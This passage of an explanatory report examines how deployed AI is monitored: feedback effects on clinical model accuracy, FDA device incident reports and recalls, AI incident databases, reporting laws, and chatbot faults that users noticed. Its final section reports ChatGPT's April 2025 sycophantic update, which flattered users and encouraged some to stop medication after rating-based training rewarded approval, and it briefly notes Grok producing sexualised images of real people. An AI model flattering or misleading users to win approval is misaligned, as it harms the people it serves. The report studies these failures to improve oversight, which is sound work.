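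Cost here is a surrogate endpoint for health, and its relation to health differs between Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

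New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum makes the software, demanding that it stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company welcomed the study's validation that "the cost model was highly predictive of cost". It added that the score was one of many inputs to the decision and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important. At the hospital in the study, however, doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and chance could explain the difference.

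Optum repeated the analysis and got the same result, according to a 2019 news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. Working with Obermeyer's team, it tried predicting other variables as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. That figure comes from a test, so it doesn't show what hospitals later used.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Both models had these faults from the start. Outcomes are harder to use for detecting when a good model begins to fail, because by then the hospital is acting on its predictions, and those actions can change the outcomes. This effect is called *performativity*. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large performative effect. If the care programme had made high-scoring patients much healthier within the year, their later health would have been a poor test of the scores.

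Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients by their risk of dying. It flags 200 whose risk is 50% and does not flag the other 800, whose risk is 5%. Doctors then give every flagged patient a treatment that cuts that risk by 60%.

| | If nobody is treated | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Deaths among the other 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
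| Sensitivity | 100 ÷ 140 = 71% | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The model identifies the same patients as before and has helped save 60 lives, yet every accuracy figure in the table has fallen because the patients whom the treatment saved now count as false alarms. A more effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) reproduced this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model and real hospital records. They simulated doctors who treated some of the flagged patients and prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, although the model had not changed.

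A standard monitoring plan could therefore lead a hospital to withdraw a model because it works. *SMART* (2026), which proposes a format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan with a quarterly review. The hospital must validate the model again if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the outcome's frequency changes by more than 10%. In the example above, the AUROC falls to 0.66 and deaths fall from 140 to 80, and either change would trigger a new validation. That is harmless if the staff then look at how treatment has changed. But if they simply retrained the model on the new data, it would give the flagged patients a 20% risk, and doctors might stop treating them.

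### Self-fulfilling predictions

The opposite error is more dangerous because it triggers no alarm. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, when only 60 would die with treatment. Doctors believe the prediction and withdraw treatment, and 90 die. The model's measured accuracy for this group is then 90% instead of 60%, because withdrawing treatment caused 30 more deaths.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a more subtle case. A cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy, which has unpleasant side effects, only to patients likely to live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.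 The centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped and gives it to those it doesn't help. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model separates them even better than before.

A change in accuracy can be a good or bad sign, depending on whom the hospital treated before and how it uses the predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze this for a simple setting with two kinds of patient, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and nothing else has changed.

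| Before the model, doctors treated | With the model, doctors treat only | A rise in AUROC means | A fall in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The example of the 200 flagged patients belongs in the top row, and the radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom one. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so an analyst can't use the table to decide a real case. But it shows that an analyst who sees only the AUROC can't tell benefit from harm.

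Another common check, calibration, has a similar weakness. A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% have the outcome. Hospitals tend to be reassured when a model stays calibrated after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated on historical records stays calibrated only if doctors' treatment decisions haven't changed, or have changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In that setting, a model that was meant to improve treatment and stays perfectly calibrated has made no difference to outcomes. In a real hospital, a model could also stay calibrated because two changes cancelled out, for instance if treatment improved while patients became sicker.

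Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that, despite this, guidance from American and European drug and device regulators focuses on monitoring predictive performance. They argue that hospitals should give priority to monitoring changes in treatment and patient outcomes.

### Comparing patients with and without the model

The simplest way to follow that advice is to compare deaths before and after the hospital starts using the model, but a new drug, a mild winter or a change in admissions can also alter the death rate. In a *cluster-randomised trial*, the hospital avoids this problem by randomly choosing which wards or groups of doctors get the model, then comparing outcomes for all their patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to deploy. Performativity doesn't distort the result, because the trial measures the effect of acting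 on predictions.

The trial assumes that doctors without the model don't learn its predictions from colleagues who have it. It also needs many patients. In the example above, the model reduces deaths from 14% to 8%, which a trial with a thousand patients in each group would probably detect. Detecting a reduction from 14% to 13% would take about 18,000 patients in each group if their outcomes were independent, and more in practice because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

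A hospital that plans to give every ward the model can stagger the rollout by switching the model on in each ward at a randomly chosen date. During the rollout, the analyst can compare wards that have the model with wards still waiting for it. Because more wards have the model later on, the analyst has to separate its effect from any general trend over those months. Once the last ward has switched over, no comparison group remains. A staggered rollout can therefore show that a model helped when it was new, but not that it started to fail two years later.

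Outcomes alone also can't show why a model isn't helping, so a hospital could replace the model when the problem lies elsewhere. Ansari and colleagues point out that even if the predictions are excellent, patients may do no better because doctors distrust the alerts or because no effective treatment exists.

### Withholding some alerts

A hospital can keep checking a model's predictions by withholding its output from doctors for a random share of patients. The software still calculates and stores these patients' scores. If the patients receive the care they would have had without the model, their outcomes show whether the scores are still accurate.

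Suppose the hospital in the example withholds the alert for 20 of the 200 flagged patients. About 10 of the 20 would likely die, compared with about 36 of the other 180. A death rate near 50% in the small group would show that the model still identifies the right people. But with only 20 patients, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 385 patients, and withholding an effective treatment from them would cause about 115 additional deaths.

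Ansari and colleagues object to the method on ethical grounds. They describe it as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, and warn that it may put patients at risk or unfairly deny them resources once the tool has become part of standard care. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice. They would ideally have tested both versions of the Epic model with no alerts from either, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

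The objection assumes that the alerts help patients, but the radiotherapy example shows that even an accurate model may not. If nobody has tested whether patients benefit, those without alerts may be no worse off, and may even be safer. The model at Michigan did no better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis, so it would have been hard to argue that patients there had a right to its alerts. The case for withholding alerts is therefore strongest when a model is new, and weakest after a trial has shown that its alerts save lives.

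Hospitals can compare two versions of a model without withholding alerts from anyone. When the four health systems switched to Epic's new model, Wong, Currey and colleagues kept the old one running silently, so every patient had a score from both. Comparing the scores with patient outcomes shows which version predicts better, but doctors responded only to the new one, and their responses may have affected the outcomes used to judge both.

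### Adjusting for treatment

If withholding alerts is unacceptable, an analyst can try to calculate what would have happened without them. The hospital records who received treatment, and the analyst estimates how many deaths it prevented. Ansari and colleagues derive formulas for this. For the positive predictive value, theirs amounts to

value without treatment = observed value + deaths prevented ÷ patients flagged.

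In the example, that is 40 ÷ 200 + 60 ÷ 200 = 50%, which is the model's true value. Similarly, the sensitivity is (40 + 60) ÷ (80 + 60) = 71%.

The result depends on the estimate that treatment prevented 60 deaths. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, and records don't capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside. Treated patients may therefore die more often than untreated patients with similar records, which makes the treatment look less effective than it is. If the analyst concluded that treatment cut deaths by 30% instead of 60%, the 40 observed deaths would imply only 57 without treatment. The estimated positive predictive value would be 29%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that its model had deteriorated.

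The method therefore assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who were treated and those who weren't had the same prospects apart from the effect of the treatment. Hospital data can't prove this. Adding treatment to the model as an input doesn't avoid the assumption, and it can make the predictions worse. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its predicted risk for patients whose risk has just fallen.

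In simulations, Ansari and colleagues' corrected figures closely matched the true ones. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected figures were off by about 40% for sensitivity and about 65% for positive predictive value. Nobody has yet shown that the correction works as well on a deployed model, where the analyst doesn't know the true figures. The correction also works only for models that make one prediction per patient about a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't fit a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

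If doctors learn of the model's predictions only through alerts, the death rate among patients it doesn't flag needs no correction. The model doesn't affect these patients' care, so their death rate in the example is 5% whether or not doctors treat the flagged patients. A rise to 8% would mean that the model was missing more people or that the patients arriving at the hospital were sicker, since successful treatment of flagged patients couldn't cause it. This is a useful first check that requires only a count of deaths among patients without an alert.

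Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied how to turn such figures into continuous monitoring. They simulated a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital and compared six procedures, each pairing one of three performance measures with one of two data sources. The procedures differed in how quickly they detected a fault, how easy their results were to interpret and which assumptions they needed. A hospital therefore has to consider the likely treatments when choosing its measure.

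Ansari and colleagues identify limits of two methods from Feng's group. Both keep a running total of the evidence that performance has changed, a technique related to the control charts used in factories. The method that checks calibration becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more, which is also when performativity distorts the data most. The method that checks predictive values works only if the treatment was not in use before the model was introduced. Both methods can detect a change in performance but do not estimate its size.

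### Late and missing outcomes

All these methods depend on each patient's outcome, and some outcomes take time. If a model predicts deaths within 30 days, nobody can fully score today's predictions for a month, a problem called *label delay*. If the model breaks on 1 March and the hospital reviews its performance on 1 April, almost all the patients from March are still within their 30 days. Counting everyone not known to have died as a survivor will make the death rate for March look too low, and leaving those patients out will make it look far too high because only the deaths remain.

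The analyst can either wait until May or compare every month's patients after the same shorter period, such as seven days. The shorter period gives an earlier warning but misses any failure that affects only later deaths.

Other outcomes never reach the hospital's records. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, 755 sepsis cases ended in death during the hospital stay, but 906 ended in death within 30 days. At least 151 of the 906 deaths, or one in six, therefore came after the stay, and a hospital that recorded only how each stay ended would have missed them. The share was at least 27% at Michigan, compared with at least 6% at Oregon Health & Science University. A hospital that began to discharge patients earlier could record fewer deaths even if just as many patients died.

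The usual definition of sepsis also depends on what doctors do. Under the criteria that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so someone whose sepsis nobody noticed doesn't count as a case. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture that leads to a patient being recorded as a case, which makes the model look better than it is.

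Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 40 of them. Doctors test and treat 90% of the flagged patients but only half of the others. The records will then contain 36 flagged cases and 30 unflagged ones, so the model's sensitivity will appear to be 55% when it is actually 40%. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. However, the old model's alerts may already have influenced whom doctors tested.

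The recorded time of onset can be misleading too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. A model could therefore predict the official onset several hours early and still be too late to help.

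### How many hospitals check?

There appears to be no published count of hospitals that track patients' outcomes after installing a model, but the available evidence suggests that systematic monitoring is uncommon. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for monitoring after deployment. The share of models that are monitored could be higher or lower, because some hospitals may monitor products that came without a plan and some plans may never be carried out. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most deployed clinical AI is never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no supporting figures.

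Many hospitals don't check a sepsis model on their own patients before using it, according to research that Wong, Currey and colleagues cite. In their own study, catching 60% of sepsis cases with the new Epic model required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that used another's threshold without checking it locally could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

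Even this study, one of the largest of a deployed clinical model, was designed to measure how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether fewer patients died. Where hospitals don't collect that evidence, a failing model may be discovered only if a staff member suspects a problem and reports it, for example through the FDA's system for problems with medical devices.

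## Do incident reports catch failures that official figures miss?

An *incident report* describes one event in which a product harmed someone or could have done so. For medical AI, such reports are often among the first evidence from real patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) explains that most AI devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker doesn't have to run a trial on patients, so the official evidence may be limited to accuracy figures from stored scans, or may include no clinical evaluation at all.

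Once a device is in use, makers and hospitals must report serious failures. Their reports have exposed problems that accuracy figures leave out, such as poor input data and emergency alerts that never reached staff. But about half of recalled AI devices had no report or safety notice on file.

### What device makers must report

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would likely kill or seriously injure someone the next time. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public.

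According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals have ten working days to report a serious injury to the device's manufacturer, and they report it to the FDA only if they don't know who made the device. Manufacturers must also check each complaint they receive to see whether it describes a reportable event. They therefore decide what goes into many of the reports about their own devices. Doctors and patients can also report to the FDA directly, but they don't have to.

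Each report in the FDA's medical device database classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. It has fields for the date, the place, the reporter's occupation and the type of device problem, followed by a written account. No field shows how many times people used the device without trouble. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone can't establish how often an event happens or what caused it.

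In March 2026, the FDA launched a new platform for all its adverse event reports and said the platform would replace MAUDE by the end of May. In August, *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. The new platform is meant to offer easier searches and immediate publication, but neither would supply the missing exposure figures.

### What reports about AI devices contain

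*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, with 319 for a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and 275 for DarioHealth's home blood glucose monitor. The paper also says that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in its own breakdown the four largest product categories account for only 776 reports, or 82%.

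These two products aren't necessarily the least safe, since their makers may simply have more customers or report more conscientiously. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were mistakes by users, including one who had used expired test strips. A system that sends hospital patients' heart readings to staff had only two reports, but both were reports of it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient was severely harmed. Two reports are too few for a statistical test, but they are reason enough to ask why the alerts failed.

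The event categories can mislead too. MAUDE listed two deaths among the 943 reports. Both people had used the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a patient got a reassuring result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, and later developed severe chest pain. A human analyst's mistake had caused the wrong result, so Babic and colleagues question whether the report should count as an injury caused by the device. But the report was useful because it covered the whole service, including an error that a test of the software alone would not have revealed.

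Many reports leave out basic facts, and those about AI devices leave out more than most:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing locations are a particular problem for AI because a model's accuracy can vary widely between sites, as the Epic sepsis model's did between hospitals. An analyst who doesn't know where events happened can't tell whether they cluster at one site.

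Some of the gaps come from how the FDA lets companies report. For years it allowed some of them to send quarterly spreadsheets instead of separate reports, and it said it had ended this practice in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found summary reporting had continued through exemptions the FDA never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the company described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem". In another 11%, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. These figures are for medical devices in general, but they show that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a usable report.

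Reports can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody measured. An earlier Australian study examined 266 MAUDE reports about AI devices. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* says that 82% of the events involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, while 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Patients came to harm in 16% of the events, and mistakes in using the device were more common in those events than in the rest. A developer who tests an algorithm on clean stored images would see none of the data problems and few of the mistakes. The percentages cover only what people reported, though, and a blurred scan is much easier to notice than a subtle error in a risk score.

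### Do reports come before recalls?

Recalls offer a rough way to check how many faulty devices the reports identify. In a *recall*, a company corrects a product or removes it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but did not offer others.

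In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. They also searched for each device in MAUDE and in a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers issue these notices when they correct a problem.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
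| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Adding up the rows shows that companies recalled 14 of the 52 devices with a MAUDE report, or 27%, compared with 3.4% of the devices without one. Devices with a report were therefore about eight times as likely to be recalled. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no MAUDE report, so an analyst who relied on the database would have missed two-thirds of them.

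Both results need some caution. Ren and colleagues counted every report up to August 2024, and some may have arrived after the recall. A popular device will also attract more reports and more scrutiny from its maker, even if it is no worse than others. A recall without a report isn't always a failure of reporting, because the maker may have found the fault in its own tests and fixed it before anyone was hurt. To distinguish these recalls from ones where reporting failed, an analyst would need to know how the maker discovered each fault.

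An AI device can meet every requirement for sale without a clinical performance study, but the recall studies link the lack of one to more frequent recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found a link in the same direction after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance.

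### Failures that no single case reveals

Some faults in an AI device never produce a reportable event. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be working perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues extend the example to 100 patients who all receive a prediction of 80%, of whom only 30 have the disease. The model is clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees only a few of the 70 healthy patients has nothing to report, because each one looks like an expected exception.

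A useless device can also go unreported. If doctors in an emergency department find that an AI tool doesn't help them, they will probably just ignore it. Nobody was injured and nothing malfunctioned, so the maker may never hear about the problem.

Babic and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to send the FDA a quarterly update whenever they substantially change a model's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results. This would add evidence about groups of patients to a reporting system built around single events.

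The FDA has been considering the same problem. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect changes in it (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The comment period closed that December. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the year from October 2026 include finalising its guidance for manufacturers on managing AI devices throughout their lives. That guidance has been in draft since January 2025.

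A hospital can collect better reports without waiting for the regulator. Dai and colleagues take their example of an AI scribe, which writes up doctors' appointments, from a study of a real hospital system. Each report combined a clinician's comments with the scribe's text and the history of the clinician's edits. An analyst can see from the edits what the tool got wrong, even if the clinician wrote only "bad note". By grouping similar corrections, the analyst could find the errors with scheduled medicines even though each comment concerns one patient. The hospital can also count the notes the scribe writes, so unlike the FDA it could calculate a rate for each kind of error.

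### Databases of AI incidents

Outside medicine, the public record of AI failures consists mainly of databases that volunteers and researchers compile from the news. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had already passed that of 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, attributes part of the rise to closer media attention. Journalists cover only some incidents, and volunteers submit only some of those.

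A count of entries is also a poor measure of the amount of harm. The database combines all the news reports about one event into a single entry, whether the event hurt one person or thousands. From late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let people make sexualised images of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If a database records this as one incident, it counts the same as one wrongful arrest.

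The entries are often too broad to be useful to an operator. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software that the city had banned. The entry covers the decision to use the software and doesn't record how often the software identified the wrong person. In more than a third of the incidents since 2023, nobody knows which company's AI was involved. When a scam circulates on Facebook, for instance, news reports may name Meta but not the tool that made the fake video.

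The databases do show who gets hurt. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. In most of them, the people harmed were not the ones using the system. The women in Grok's images, for example, could be harmed without ever opening the app. A company that looks for harm only in user complaints or surveys could easily miss these women, and the users who made the images have no reason to object. xAI restricted the feature only after a public outcry. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot before the restriction or soon after it, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation.

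Li and colleagues warn that the incidents they studied probably aren't representative. Both databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual loss of people's ability to think critically, rarely appear. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst, so some severity ratings are partly guesses. In one such report, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have a dog put down, which may have been the right advice.

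Like complaints, these entries can reveal a type of harm but can't show how often it occurs without usage figures, which Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate separately. The same gap exists in medicine, where *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of the evidence on healthcare AI, found no single estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for how much people use the technology.

### Which incidents must AI companies report?

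News coverage would matter less if companies had to report incidents themselves. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) identify only four places that had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The table compares three of these rules, as adopted, with the US reporting rule for medical devices.

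| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rule | Manufacturers and importers to the FDA; hospitals to the manufacturer or the FDA | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happens again |
| EU AI Act | AI providers to national regulators | A death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights |
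| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models to the state | Death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | AI service providers to the government | Illegal content |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose advice from the chatbot in the earlier examples damages the kidneys of 200 people in a month, in separate conversations. SB 53 would not require a report, because no single incident reaches the threshold and nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it. The EU rule might require one if it covers the chatbot and the company learns that the advice caused the damage. China's threshold depends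 on whether the content is legal, and bad advice about painkillers may well be legal.

Of the four rules, only the device rule explicitly covers ordinary malfunctions that haven't yet hurt anyone. Covering them helps with early warning. The two reports about missing emergency alerts reached the FDA under a rule of this kind, before a patient had died.

Two of the laws also provide for reports from the public. SB 53 provides for people to report incidents to the state, and China requires companies to give users a way to report problems. These reports could reveal harms below the legal thresholds, but only when people suspect that an AI system was responsible and know where to report it.

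### Arguments for and against a wider duty

Companies know much more than regulators about how their systems fail, and they have little reason to volunteer it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that a duty to report adverse events would narrow this gap without requiring the government to predict every risk. Several American agencies can already order recalls or punish deceptive practices, but they often lack evidence of where AI is causing harm, which a reporting system could supply.

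One objection to incident reporting is its cost, though running the database is the cheap part. The FDA says its old systems handled about 6 million reports a year, on everything from vaccines to pet food, at a cost of about $37 million, or roughly $6 a report. That figure excludes the cost of companies' own investigations and of the experts who have to read the results. A small AI developer could find those investigations expensive, and a regulator with few technical staff could struggle to learn anything from the reports.

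Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that few are designed both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible. If a report can lead to a fine, people will stay silent when they can. American aviation deals with this by running separate systems. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power over airlines, while the aviation regulator enforces the rules. The drawback is that some of the most candid reports can't be used to hold anyone to account.

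The objection with the most evidence is that nobody will read the reports. MAUDE contains thousands of entries with no identified problem, and Babic and colleagues found very little oversight of what companies submit. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague duties could overwhelm regulators with poor reports. They suggest that companies should at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events, with a voluntary scheme for less serious harms.

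This would keep the mandatory reports few enough to read, but cases like the kidney patients' would be left to the voluntary scheme, where most harm goes unreported. A company could cover such cases with modest effort by reporting each quarter how many conversations it had and how many complaints of each kind it received per million conversations. A regulator could then see a rise in complaints about medication without reading each one, and ask for details only when the rate changed.

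Companies can report such totals only if they ask users the right questions. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers offer no way to report harm, and that others' forms don't always ask what harm occurred.

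## Have users noticed failing chatbots before the tests did?

Chatbot developers constantly hear from users through ratings, feedback commands and complaints on Reddit and X, even without a proper form for reporting harm. Three times between April 2025 and April 2026, users of ChatGPT or Claude complained about real faults that the developer's tests had missed or that the developer had thought minor. OpenAI and Anthropic then published dated accounts of what went wrong, so outsiders can compare the complaints with the test results.

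The two episodes involving Claude were quality failures, while the ChatGPT episode also raised safety concerns. The evidence about people in mental distress is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's published figures describe ChatGPT's answers, not what happened to the people who received them.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its replies were aimed at pleasing people even when that was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

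| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Tests look good, but some expert testers feel that the model is slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
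| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation |

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run the model on stored prompts, had generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which compares the reactions of a small group trying the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy but, as with the kidney patients, none of the pre-launch tests tracked the problem.

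Users' ratings, testers' impressions and public complaints about the model differed. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were favourable, but they weren't an independent check, because OpenAI had also used these ratings as a reward in training. It had therefore partly trained the model to win the approval that the A/B test then measured. OpenAI believes this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

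A rating also covers only one answer, at the moment the user reads it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, and become suspicious only after ChatGPT says the same about five more plans.

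Some expert testers rightly worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to good results from two kinds of test than to these vague concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

Public complaints were much more specific. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe reports that ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. They date the update to the third week of April, slightly earlier than OpenAI does, so some of the first posts may have been about an older version. They consider users' feedback essential to the rollback. OpenAI thanked everyone who spoke up, but it was also watching usage and other internal signals that weekend, and it hasn't said which evidence led it to roll back the update.

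The testers therefore noticed something before the public did. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, in far more situations than testers could try, and within days their examples had made the problem obvious. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

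### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why Anthropic didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
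| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent work | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
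| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The usual tests showed no decline over several weeks |

Anthropic knew from its tests that the first change, which reduced how much Claude reasoned, would make it slightly less capable, but expected users to welcome the faster answers. Users said they would rather have better answers by default and choose faster ones for simple tasks. Their complaints showed that Anthropic had misjudged what users valued, which no test of coding ability could have revealed.

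The second change contained a bug that passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after a long break. The software instead deleted it again at every later step, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Even after engineers started looking, they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

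The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models they tested. Anthropic found this fault with a test four days after release, but ran it only because users had already complained about other problems.

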